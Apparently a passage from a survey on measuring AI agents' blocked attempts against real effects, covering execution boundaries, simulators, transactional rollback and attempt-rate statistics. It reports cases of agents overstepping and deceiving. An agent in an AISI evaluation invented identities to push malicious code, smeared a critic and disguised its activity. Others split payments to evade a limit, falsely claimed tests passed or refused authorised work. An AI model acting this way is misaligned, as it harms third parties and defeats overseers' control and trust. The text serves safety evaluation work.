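The two papers use "execute" differently. In *Fig*, an action is executed only if it takes place, so a blocked action is attempted but not executed. In *RECREATIONWORLD*, an executed operation is one that the agent issued, even if it was blocked. Comparing "executed" actions across the two papers would therefore mean comparing completed operations with attempts. The counts also have different units. *Fig* gives each game one label however often the player tries, while a single run in *RECREATIONWORLD* can add dozens of attempts to the mean.

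### Operations, targets or runs

The choice of unit can change which of two agents looks worse. Suppose two agents each carry out 20 tasks under a rule against reading files outside the project folder. In 12 of its runs, agent A requests the same shared settings file, retrying after each refusal until it has asked five times. Agent B keeps to the rule in 18 runs, but in each of the other two it requests files from 12 different private folders, for a total of 24 folders. Agent A looks worse if we count runs with a forbidden request, while agent B looks worse if we count the folders each agent tried to reach.

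| Unit | Agent A | Agent B | Higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 60 | 24 | A |
| Distinct targets | 1 | 24 | B |
| Runs with at least one attempt | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 | A |

A averages 3.0 attempts per run and B averages 1.2. A reader who sees only these means would miss that all of A's attempts concern one file, possibly because something in its instructions refers to it, and that B's come from two unusual runs that somebody should read.

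Operation counts are especially sensitive to retries. If A's harness ended the task after the first refusal, A would have 12 attempts instead of 60 and would drop below B, although its initial decisions were the same. Counts also depend on the layer where attempts are recorded. If B went through its 12 folders with one shell command per run, it made two attempts at the harness and 24 at the kernel. In its separate analysis of tool use, *RECREATIONWORLD* counts a shell call as one call even if it contains several operations, but counts separately each click or keystroke made through a dedicated tool. That suits a study of how agents divide work between tools, but it would make an agent that mostly uses the shell look less active than it was.

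The share of runs is usually the safest measure for comparing agents, because a run is what the experimenter repeats. The number of distinct targets is more useful for judging what was at risk. A reader can calculate all three measures from a log that records every event with its run, target and time, but can't recover the other two from a published total.

### Hard cases

**A mistyped path.** An agent that means to read `/home/dana/notes.txt` requests `/home/dan/notes.txt`, which belongs to another user, and the kernel refuses. This is a blocked attempt, because the definition depends on what the agent submitted, not what it intended. If the folder `dan` doesn't exist, the attempt was allowed but failed. Whether the request was a mistake is a question of intent, which the next call often answers. An agent that immediately requests the correct path probably mistyped the first one.

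The command `test -w report.txt` checks whether the account may write to the file, without writing anything. This counts as an attempt to check permission, not to write, and a cautious agent should be free to do it. But if permission is denied, the kernel returns the same error code as for a refused write, so a script that counts these codes would include a blocked write that was never attempted. If the agent instead tries to open the file for writing, that counts as an attempt to open it for writing, even if the agent only wanted to find out whether it could.

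In a **dry run**, a program lists what it would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. At the harness, this counts as an attempt to run a program, but the deletions remain proposals because no deletion request reaches the kernel. A detector that searches commands for the words `git clean` would miss this distinction. If the agent requests a real deletion and the harness quietly simulates it, the agent has still attempted the deletion at the harness, because it submitted the real operation.

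A user stops a command after it has deleted 400 of 1,000 files. This is one unfinished attempt at the harness, but 400 completed deletions at the kernel, where the other 600 were never submitted. Describing the outcome as "cancelled" omits the 400 deletions, which matter to anyone who needs those files. If the command was instead sending requests to another company's server, the outcome of the last request may be unknown.

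Yu and colleagues' simulated bank also explicitly forbade splitting a payment to avoid the $1,000 limit. In one example, an agent that had to move $2,000 said it would make two transactions, then sent $1,000 twice. Yu and colleagues define attempts as blocked tool calls. If the check examines only the size of each transfer, both transfers pass and the number of attempts is zero, even though the agent succeeded in splitting the payment.

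The operation to count here is the pair of transfers. The first is harmless on its own, and the breach occurs with the second. A program could add up all transfers to one recipient within a day, but it would also flag two separate invoices of $1,000. The rule forbids splitting *in order to* avoid the limit, so establishing this breach requires some evidence of purpose, which the agent's announcement provides in the example. For most other rules, a breach can be established separately from intent.

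**A command that the agent only claims to have run.** An agent reports that all tests passed, but the record contains no call that could have run them. The agent made no attempt at any layer. Under the rubrics of Gu and colleagues, too, a player's own report is not enough for an attempt. The false report may breach a separate rule about honesty and should have its own entry. Before concluding that the command never ran, a reviewer has to check that the log covers every way it could have run, including through tools on the model provider's servers.

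### Code that a maintainer rejected

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

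In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It submitted the code as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainer can accept or reject, and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Willison (2026), quoting AISI's technical report, adds that the agent had apparently picked the project by mistake, believing it was connected to its task. A suspicious outsider ran the code in their own sandbox, and the agent briefly had access to that sandbox.

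"The attack failed" describes only one of these operations:

| Operation | Who could refuse it | State |
|---|---|---|
| Create accounts under false identities | GitHub | Completed |
| Submit the code for review | GitHub | Completed |
| Add the code to the project | The maintainer | Blocked |
| Run the code on an outsider's system | The outsider | Completed, inside a sandbox |

The insertion failed, but contacting the maintainer still had an effect because a real person received a deceptive request and had to deal with it. According to SC Media, a trade publication, the agent then used a second account to discredit a man who had warned the maintainer about the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that some actions had a limited real-world effect.

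The numbers here also depend on whether you count runs or actions. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). IST counts 17 actions, 15 of them by Mythos 5, but AISI's own page is the better source.

Most of the 19 cases belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, and AISI stresses that they were not separate incidents. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. A statistical interval that treats the runs as independent could therefore be too narrow.

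As for what the agents knew, AISI had not told them to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or approval, or to limit their use of the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. GitHub confirmed that some actions broke its terms of service, but the agent had not disobeyed any instruction from AISI. It could still have inferred that the maintainer would object. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Willison reproduces a summary of its reasoning in which it planned to delay a supportive comment so that the comment would seem independent.

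This is good evidence that the agent meant to deceive whoever was reading, but it doesn't establish that the agent believed it was dealing with real people. AISI describes the evidence on that point as mixed and says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

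## Blocking, simulating or holding an operation, and how the agent responds

In the evaluation that AISI disclosed, the agents' operations went straight to real services. A designer who intercepts an operation before it reaches a real service can refuse it with an error, return an invented result, run it in a disposable copy of the system, or hold it for a later decision. In every case the agent receives some reply and bases its next step on it, so the choice also affects which later attempts appear in the log.

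| Response | What the evaluator learns | Harm still possible | How the agent may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse with an error | That the agent submitted the operation, but not what it would have done | Anything the agent can reach by another route | It retries, looks for another way or gives up |
| Return an invented result | What the agent does next if it believes the result | Very little, if every tool is simulated | It works from a state that doesn't exist |
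| Run it in a disposable copy | What the operation does to the copy | Disclosure of data in the copy | Much as it would on the real system, if the copy is accurate |
| Hold it for a later decision | How the operation fits into the whole task | Effects that the final check wrongly approves | It has to carry on without the real outcome |

### Refusals in ordinary work

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how coding agents cope with security limits that companies commonly set. Their software, Boundary-Bench, adds such limits to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve in a terminal, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. They tested 12 pairs of model and harness, including Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build. Each pair attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels:

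| Policy level | Account | Network | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Root, the administrator account | Open | Writable |
| Non-root | Ordinary user | Open | No added limits |
| Strictest | Ordinary user who can't gain further privileges | 205 approved domains and the address of the harness's vendor | Read-only outside a small set of working folders |

Linux enforces the limits on every process the agent starts, but nobody tells the agent about them, so it sees only ordinary errors. A request to an unapproved domain gets an HTTP 403 ("Forbidden") error, and a write to a location that isn't allowed fails because the file system is read-only. Any website can also return a 403 itself, so the agent has little basis for telling a company's policy from a problem with the site.

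A strict policy can also make a task impossible. For 82 of the 89 tasks, the researchers confirmed that a solution exists under the strictest policy. The benchmark's own reference solution still worked for 50 of them, and the researchers wrote new ones for the other 32. The remaining seven tasks require something that the policy forbids. On the 82 solvable tasks, with 2,952 runs at each level, the outcomes were as follows:

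| Policy level | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Success fell by 7.4 percentage points, and most of the added failures were timeouts. Early stops hardly increased, which suggests that agents rarely gave up at the first obstacle. However, a failed run counts as an early stop only if it is among the shortest tenth for its task, so an agent that tried for a while and then reported that it was stuck would count under "wrong solution".

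Most of the loss came from the 32 tasks that needed a new reference solution, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 restricted runs of two tasks by GPT-5.6 Luna and found that the added cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building software from source after the usual installation failed. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least (7.1 points), but its cost per task rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost per task rose by 21.4%.

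### How Boundary-Bench counts blocked actions

Boundary-Bench counts each denied operation as one blocked action. It identifies denials from the enforcement software's logs, such as those of the network proxy and of failed requests for administrator rights, and from typical error messages in the transcript. Repeated error messages for the same denied operation count only once, and an error message for a denial already in the logs isn't counted again. The count does not take into account whether the run succeeded.

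Davidovich and colleagues count only runs with complete evidence, because a shortened transcript can't establish that no denial occurred. That leaves 2,051 of the 3,204 runs under the strictest policy, and they treat all totals as lower bounds. Of these runs, 675 (33%) had at least one blocked action:

| Limit | Runs with a denial | Denials | Average per run with a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
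| Privilege | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| Files | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |
| Any of them | 675 | 5,800 | 8.6 |

The first three rows add up to more than 675 runs because some runs met several limits. Network denials dominate the total mainly because of repeated attempts. The researchers estimate that 62% of them involved a destination that the proxy had already blocked in the same run, and one run included 86 retries of the same destination. Package installers retry failed downloads automatically, so a single decision by the agent can produce many denials, and the evidence doesn't distinguish these from deliberate retries. The file figure may be the least complete because the enforcement logs that the paper lists don't include refused writes. Counting those denials seems to depend on error messages, which a program can suppress.

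All these blocks occurred while the agents were trying to complete normal programming tasks. Nobody had asked them to test the limits or told them the rules, so a blocked action here is not evidence of disobedience. Under a similar policy and with similar tasks, a company that investigated every run with a denial would investigate about a third of its agents' runs.

Runs with denials failed more often. On the 32 tasks with new reference solutions, 46.7% of runs with a denial succeeded, compared with 66.2% of runs without one. Davidovich and colleagues don't treat this as proof that denials cause failure, because harder tasks can lead to both. An agent that anticipates the policy and stays within it also produces no denials to count.

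### What a refusal tells the agent

Agents in Boundary-Bench received only the system's own error messages. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals with and without an explanation. Its system, LeanGuard, checks every tool call against a formal policy before the call runs. The researchers tested it with five Qwen models on simulated customer-service conversations. In one version, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange first.

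| | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

With the same models and policy, the version with explanations produced 27% fewer blocked calls. Comparing two agents by their blocked attempts therefore requires knowing what their error messages contained. About 5% of the blocked calls failed for technical reasons rather than because of the policy. The difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. Agents without LeanGuard completed 72.7% of tasks. Few refused actions went through later in either version, which is partly correct behavior, since some of them involved orders or accounts that didn't belong to the customer.

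*KAIJU* (2026) argues for a generic error instead, on the grounds that a model that learns why its call failed can adapt its next call to the limits of the policy. This concern is reasonable when an attacker's text may be influencing the agent. But a generic error makes the log harder to interpret, because a repeated request is weak evidence of disobedience if the agent wasn't told why the first was refused. A sensible compromise is to explain conditions that the agent can legitimately meet, such as a required confirmation, and record the details of security rules only in the log.

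Models also respond differently to the same refusal. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool refused to return passages for questions it could not answer. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku 4.5 then declined to answer in 83.7% of these cases on average, up from 24.4% with an ordinary search tool. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, and an instruction in the prompt affected these models more than the refusal did.

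A notice can sometimes stop an agent without any enforcement. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a server that displayed a message denying access to agents. The login still worked, and the task was only to check free disk space. Claude Code agents stopped even when told in the prompt that the owner had authorised the check, because they gave more weight to the server's notice. Such a notice gives the agent information that an unexplained error lacks, but it isn't an execution boundary.

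Whether an agent should look for another way depends on what the alternatives are. Boundary-Bench rewards an agent for finding another permitted route. One category in *AgentAbstain* (2026) covers tasks where a necessary tool keeps failing and no alternative exists. The agent should then report the failure, and it fails the test if it presents a workaround as a complete result. An agent may also find a route that the refusal didn't cover, as when Gemini CLI's agent completed a refused write through the shell. An error message alone often doesn't give the agent enough information to tell these situations apart.

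### Invented results

A harness can also skip an operation and return a result to the agent as if the operation had run. ToolEmu did this in 2023 with a language model that simulated the tools, which let researchers look for risky behaviour without letting agents act on real systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the safest agent in the ToolEmu study failed 23.9% of the time. Only 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified held up as real-world risks.

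Researchers still simulate tool calls instead of executing them. In *PhGPO* (2026), the simulating model receives the task, the recent tool calls, the tool's description and the arguments, and writes a short reply in the style of that tool. The simulated tools in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) also keep track of the environment's state, and they never contact real services or use real credentials. Such tests can do little harm outside the simulation as long as no real tools are connected.

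Since ToolEmu, researchers have put more work into checking simulators and basing simulated replies on real data. *SynthTools* (2025) compared a simulator with programmed tools and found that they agreed on 151 of 161 calls. Most of the differences concerned the order of checks, such as whether a tool verifies the login before or after it examines the arguments. This error is small for most purposes, but it can change a count of blocked attempts, because an unauthorised call with a faulty argument would be blocked under one order and simply fail under the other.

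*AgentOrch* (2026) tested its simulator by replaying calls recorded from real services, and reports 99.32% accuracy on side effects. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) searches a collection of recorded calls and returns an error when none fits, so the agent doesn't receive a made-up answer. The log needs to mark this error as simulated, or a reviewer could mistake a gap in the simulator's data for a fault in the real service.

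In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used simulated tools to predict how an unreleased OpenAI model would behave in the Codex sessions of the company's own employees. On live systems, the model could have caused the same harm they were trying to predict, so another model supplied the tool results. This second model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

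A judge model then received a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both the judge and the simulator used GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed errors that a different model would notice. A convincing result can also be wrong, such as a realistic file list with the wrong names. *MIRAGE* (2026) usefully scores the structure of a simulated reply separately from its values.

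In a separate test on ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues underestimated how often the model uses the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one, and suspect the software that generated the responses. They did not show that inaccurate tool results were the cause.

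### When an invented result misleads both agent and evaluator

A simulator might report that the cleanup command deleted all four files when the real kernel would have refused to delete one. The agent would then tell the developer that the folder is clean, and an evaluator relying on the transcript would count a deletion that could not have happened. If the simulator keeps no record of its replies, the files may reappear when the agent next lists the folder. The agent may then try to delete them again, adding an attempt to the log that happened only because the simulator was inconsistent.

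A simulated error can be just as misleading. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with a real messaging service and found that a baseline simulator gave generic errors where the service returned specific codes. An agent might use a specific code to correct its request, but respond to a generic error by trying a different tool. An evaluator could then blame the agent for switching tools, even though the real service would not have caused the switch.

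A simulated result can show what an agent attempts after receiving it, but is much weaker evidence that the operation would have worked or caused harm. A log should never list a simulated operation as completed. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how developers at the bank Nubank use simulated tool responses to find faults in customer-service agents early, then rely on live evaluation when deciding what to deploy.

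Unrealistic replies can also make a model suspect it is being tested and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to spot evaluations, it identified at least 98.9% of sessions from conventional tests, but also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Better simulation can reduce only the suspicion caused by the environment.

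*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes one remedy for unrealistic simulation, a filter that scores each of the simulating model's actions for realism and requests a revision if the score is too low. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts from real sessions and measures whether the simulated continuation is less realistic than the session it came from.

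A model can also make the more dangerous mistake of believing that a real system is simulated, as Claude did when it broke into production systems. Evaluators who tell a model that its environment is simulated therefore have to make sure that every tool and connection is simulated.

### Disposable copies

An evaluator can let an operation run in a disposable copy of the real environment, then delete the copy afterwards. *AgentCanary* (2026) gives agents a Linux container with working files and programs, along with local stand-ins for mail, web and business services. The programs return real error codes and deleted files stay deleted, so the evaluator can observe problems that fixed replies might hide, such as partly completed tasks. The stand-ins are still simulations and may not have the same errors and delays as the services they replace.

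A copy can also differ from the original in ownership. If the harness copies the project folder under the developer's account, that account normally owns the copied `shared` folder, so the kernel would allow the fourth deletion in the copy even though it refuses it in the original. An accurate test requires a copy that preserves ownership and permissions as well as file contents.

Copying a folder also copies any passwords in it. If the container has network access, an agent can leak them from the copy as easily as from the original, and deleting the copy doesn't undo the leak. The container can also have flaws. The agents that reached Hugging Face had started in an evaluation without direct internet access.

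### Holding a task's effects until a commit

Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues, combines a disposable copy with a delay. It treats a task as a transaction, a term from databases for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. In the paper's main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message. Cordon handles the task in five steps:

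1. **Interception.** Cordon receives each tool call before it runs and assigns it to the task's transaction. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon rejects the call or records that it crossed the boundary.
2. **Staging.** Changes to files go into a separate copy, which Chen and colleagues call shadow state. The agent's later reads include these changes, but the real files stay as they were. The Slack message waits in an outbox with its recipient and contents.
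3. **Tracking.** Cordon records which results came from which earlier ones. In this case, it links the logs to the summary and the summary to the message.
4. **Inspection.** Cordon checks the changes, the waiting message and the links between them as a whole. It looks for secrets on their way to an unauthorised recipient, for example, or untrusted text that led to a change in a sensitive file.
5. **Commit or abort.** If the transaction passes, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the message. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the message. It can also hold one action until a person has approved it.

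Chen and colleagues summarise the condition for a commit as follows:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

A transaction *T* may commit only if it is valid under the current rules *C*ₜ, its external effects *E* are still pending, and Cordon can still undo its local writes *W* and deletions *D*. *C*ₜ consists of the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time *t*.

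Cordon can't undo a message after releasing it. If the machine crashes after the release, Cordon doesn't send the message again unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. It leaves uncertain cases for audit or compensation. If the crash interrupts a running command, a person has to review it, because Cordon can't establish how far the command got.

Holding works best for actions whose results the agent doesn't need straight away. A Slack message can usually wait, but an agent that books a flight may need the booking number for its next step. If the harness makes up a number, it is simulating the result as well as holding the booking. The harness should report a held message as "queued", not "sent", so that the agent doesn't tell the user it has been sent.

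In the cleanup example, Cordon would stage the script's deletions but block its request to the storage service rather than hold it in the outbox, because commands have no network access by default. The web client would get an error, and the backups would survive. If a tool declares that it needs the network, its commands can reach approved hosts through a proxy, so approving the storage service for that tool would put the backups at risk again.

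### What Cordon prevented, and at what cost

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a policy violation, such as an unauthorised disclosure or a mass deletion. The harmful effect occurred in all 45 when the agent ran without protection. Simplified versions of existing defences prevented 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45 in time. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon inspects, and every workflow contained a violation, so a system that refused everything would also have stopped all 45.

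The tests on harmless tasks are a partial check against that. Cordon scored 90.0% on a subset of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, compared with 87.5% for the ordinary agent. Both scored 100% on a subset of Terminal-Bench. Cordon doesn't seem to interfere with routine work, but these tests don't show how often it would stop a legitimate action that resembles a violation.

On the 45 risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, when the approval policy accepted every request, and 23.6 seconds when the policy rejected risky requests. Token use fell by about a quarter in both cases. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to Cordon cutting unsafe runs short. This explanation fits the policy that rejected risky requests better than the one that accepted every request, which used fewer tokens still.

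### Undoing what has already happened

Chen and colleagues also compared Cordon's rollback with commands in Git. They used five scripted tasks in which an agent made a mistake, and ran each three times:

| Method | Median rollback time | Median differences left | Task could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.2 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11.0 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.3 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
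| Git reset and clean | 21.7 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git methods left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Git with an added cleaning step removed those files but still failed on the task where the agent had changed a file's permissions. Cordon rolls back faster than Git because it prepares for a rollback before anything goes wrong, but its full sequence of failed step, rollback and check took longer, at 179 milliseconds compared with 100 to 111 for Git.

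None of these methods can reverse an effect on another company's server. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a travel booking in which the hold on a flight is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can take back the confirmation email. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's computer would not undo the flight hold, the hotel booking or the email.

Database researchers developed sagas for such cases. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga divides a long task into smaller transactions, each with a compensating operation that counteracts it. For the hotel, this would be the cancellation. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies a similar rule to whole agent tasks: if a task doesn't meet its conditions, the system must roll back its effects or compensate for them. *Robust Agent Compensation* warns against letting a language model choose the compensating operation,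 because it might invent one that doesn't exist.

Support for undoing an agent's operations is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. Compensation also requires further operations. For example, a request to cancel a hotel booking can fail or time out, and if the log doesn't include the request, a reviewer can't tell whether the room is still booked.

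## Why attempt rates and effect rates measure different things

The effect rate is the share of runs in which a defined effect occurred, and the attempt rate is the share of runs with at least one attempt of a defined kind. Suppose one agent never attempts a harmful action, while another does so often but an execution boundary blocks every attempt. Both agents have a harmful effect rate of zero. Their attempt rates differ, but the attempt rate doesn't measure damage.

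### How attempts become effects

For one kind of effect, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, the two rates are connected like this:

*E* = *A* × *L* × *S* + *U*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *E* | The effect rate |
| *A* | The share of runs with at least one attempt that the boundary checks |
| *L* | Among those runs, the share in which the boundary lets an attempt through |
| *S* | Among the runs with a permitted attempt, the share in which one takes effect |
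| *U* | The share of all runs in which the effect occurs only through operations that the boundary doesn't check |

The equation is true by definition, as long as all five numbers come from the same runs.

*L* depends on both the boundary and how persistent the agent is. Suppose a boundary stops each attempt with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. At least one attempt gets through in 5% of runs with one attempt, and in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of runs with ten. A fixed rule produces the same result for identical calls, so this calculation applies only to attempts that differ from each other.

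*S* depends partly on the agent's ability. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a test by government AI institutes from several countries. Execution failures affected roughly 30% of the benign tasks in English, partly because of faulty tools. They warn that frequent technical failures made it hard to assess how safely the agents would behave if they were more capable. If *S* rises from 0.3 to 0.9 because a new model makes fewer mistakes, effects along the checked paths triple without any increase in attempts.

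*U* can be larger than the rest of the equation. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate that applies fixed rules to an agent's actions. Without the gate, an agent running Qwen3.5-9B made wrongful changes in 23 of 100 episodes. Replaying the transcripts through the gate triggered its rules in only three episodes, so the gate would have done nothing in at least 20 of the 23.

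### Equal effects, unequal attempts

Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 runs. The first makes a harmful attempt in 20% of them, behind a boundary that stops 95% of the attempts. The second makes an attempt in 2%, behind a boundary that stops half. To keep the numbers simple, each run has at most one attempt, every permitted attempt takes effect, and *U* is zero:

| | Frequent attempts, strong boundary | Rare attempts, weak boundary |
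|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt | 200 | 20 |
| Attempts stopped | 190 | 10 |
| Runs with an effect | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |
| Runs with an effect if the boundary fails | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |

Someone who compared only the effects would consider the agents equally safe. But if both boundaries stopped working and the agents behaved as before, the first agent would cause ten times as much harm as the second. Something as minor as a mistyped path to a hook could disable a boundary.

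The attempt rate also limits how much a boundary can achieve. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, the measured benefit of the gate tracked the share of episodes in which its rules would apply. That share was 3%, 3.5%, 24% and 24% for the four agents. A developer who tests a gate on an agent that rarely attempts forbidden actions will therefore measure a small benefit, however good the gate is.

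### What zero effects in 300 runs can establish

If the true effect rate were 1%, the chance of recording no effects in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An evaluator who records none can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1% for that agent, those tasks and that boundary. The two-sided Wilson interval puts the upper limit at 1.3%. A company that runs the agent 10,000 times a month could still have up to about 100 effects a month.

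We can infer very little about attempts from an effect rate of 1%, because the effect rate also depends on how many attempts the boundary stops. If the boundary stops 95% of attempts, an effect rate of 1% corresponds to an attempt rate of 20%. If it stops 99%, the effect rate would be 1% even if the agent made an attempt in every run.

Zero effects may not be strong evidence about the boundary either. Suppose 60 of the 300 runs contained an attempt and the boundary stopped them all. The same calculation gives 95% confidence that the boundary fails in less than about 5% of runs with an attempt. If only two runs contained an attempt, that upper limit would be 78%. If none did, the 300 runs didn't test the boundary.

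*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a rule-based gate on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads while it works on an ordinary task. In the banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of runs without the gate and in none of the 288 runs with it. The researchers also checked that the agent had attempted the attacks. In just four of the tasks, the gate refused 37 calls directed at the attacker's account, so the zero success rate is evidence about the gate.

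The zero also depends on a narrow definition of the effect. In eight of the 288 runs, the agent sent the injected payment to someone already in the account's payment history. The policy permits such payments and the benchmark doesn't count them as successful attacks, but the user still lost money to a payment they hadn't requested.

### The argument from attempts to a tendency

Many researchers want to record attempts because they think attempts reveal a tendency that effects can hide. A tendency here is how often an agent submits a kind of operation in given circumstances, whatever its reasons. The argument has five premises:

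1. Whether an agent submits an operation depends on the agent and its situation, including its task, instructions, tools and any earlier refusals.
2. Whether the operation takes effect also depends on the boundary and the system behind it.
3. A boundary can therefore make effects rare while attempts remain common.
4. The attempts that the evaluator counted would have caused harm if they had gone through.
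5. Behind a different boundary, the agent would make such attempts about as often.

If all five are true, the attempt rate helps predict how much harm the agent would cause behind a weaker boundary, which the effect rate alone can't do. The first three are hard to dispute. Most objections are to the last two, which are empirical claims whose truth can vary between tests.

Harmless attempts can inflate an attempt rate. In Boundary-Bench, a third of ordinary programming runs contained a blocked action, and nobody had told the agents the rules. If 90% of the first agent's attempts in the example were mistyped paths and automatic retries, and all of the second agent's were harmful, both agents would have a harmful-attempt rate of 2% and the tenfold difference between them would disappear. It is therefore better to publish attempts by kind than to leave them out, because an effect rate misses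 the harmful attempts that the boundary stopped.

Blocking can also change what the agent attempts next. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes tests in which a monitor blocked calls that broke a prescribed procedure and warned the model. The models repeated the blocked call on their next turn only 0.16% to 4.08% of the time, depending on the kind of rule. But most of them made more calls overall, about six more per run for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ten more for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. When the monitor ended the run instead, the number of calls fell or barely changed for most models. A count of all attempts therefore depends on how the boundary responds. The share of runs with at least one attempt is less affected by this, because a run is counted at its first attempt, before the boundary has refused that kind of operation. But it can't be used to predict what the agent would have done if the attempt had succeeded.

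Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Seah and colleagues noticed signs of this in at least seven English-language runs. In one, an agent carried out a request for a fake identity while advising the user to use "such simulations" responsibly. The suspicion may have made a harmful attempt more likely, as it did when Claude wrongly concluded that the systems it was attacking were simulated. A model could instead hold back during a test to appear safe. Test awareness can distort either rate, and a single correction factor won't fix the error because it can go in both directions.

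Small details of a test can change the attempt rate. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed the harmful tools in an existing benchmark, for instance from `DNSPoisoning` to `DNSConfiguration`, and left the attacks and the scoring unchanged. The share of runs in which the agent called the harmful tool rose from 47.6% to 61.7% for GPT-5-mini and from 23.0% to 36.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The original names may have made the models suspect a test, or the new names may have made the tools sound more useful. In a second benchmark, the researchers gave neutrally named tools alarming names, and GPT-5-mini's rate fell by 11.0 points. New names that were equally long and complex but not alarming lowered it by 8.5 points. An attempt rate measured with one set of tool names may therefore not apply to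 another.

The argument is reasonable for deployments that resemble the test, but it weakens as the tasks, tools and error messages diverge from those in the test. Both rates also give a trivial operation the same weight as a catastrophic one, so severity needs a separate measure, discussed below.

### The simulated bank

Yu and colleagues, whose bank with a $1,000 limit per transfer appeared earlier, published a direct comparison of the two rates in March 2026. They measured the effect rate with a version of the bank that recorded forbidden transfers and let them complete, and the attempt rate with a version that refused them. In a third condition, the model had no tools and could only answer in text. The 1,500 cases covered the three conditions, five kinds of prompt, and two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B.

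Llama's attempt rate was 82% and its effect rate was 41% on prompts that required arithmetic before the transfer. Yu and colleagues conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions.

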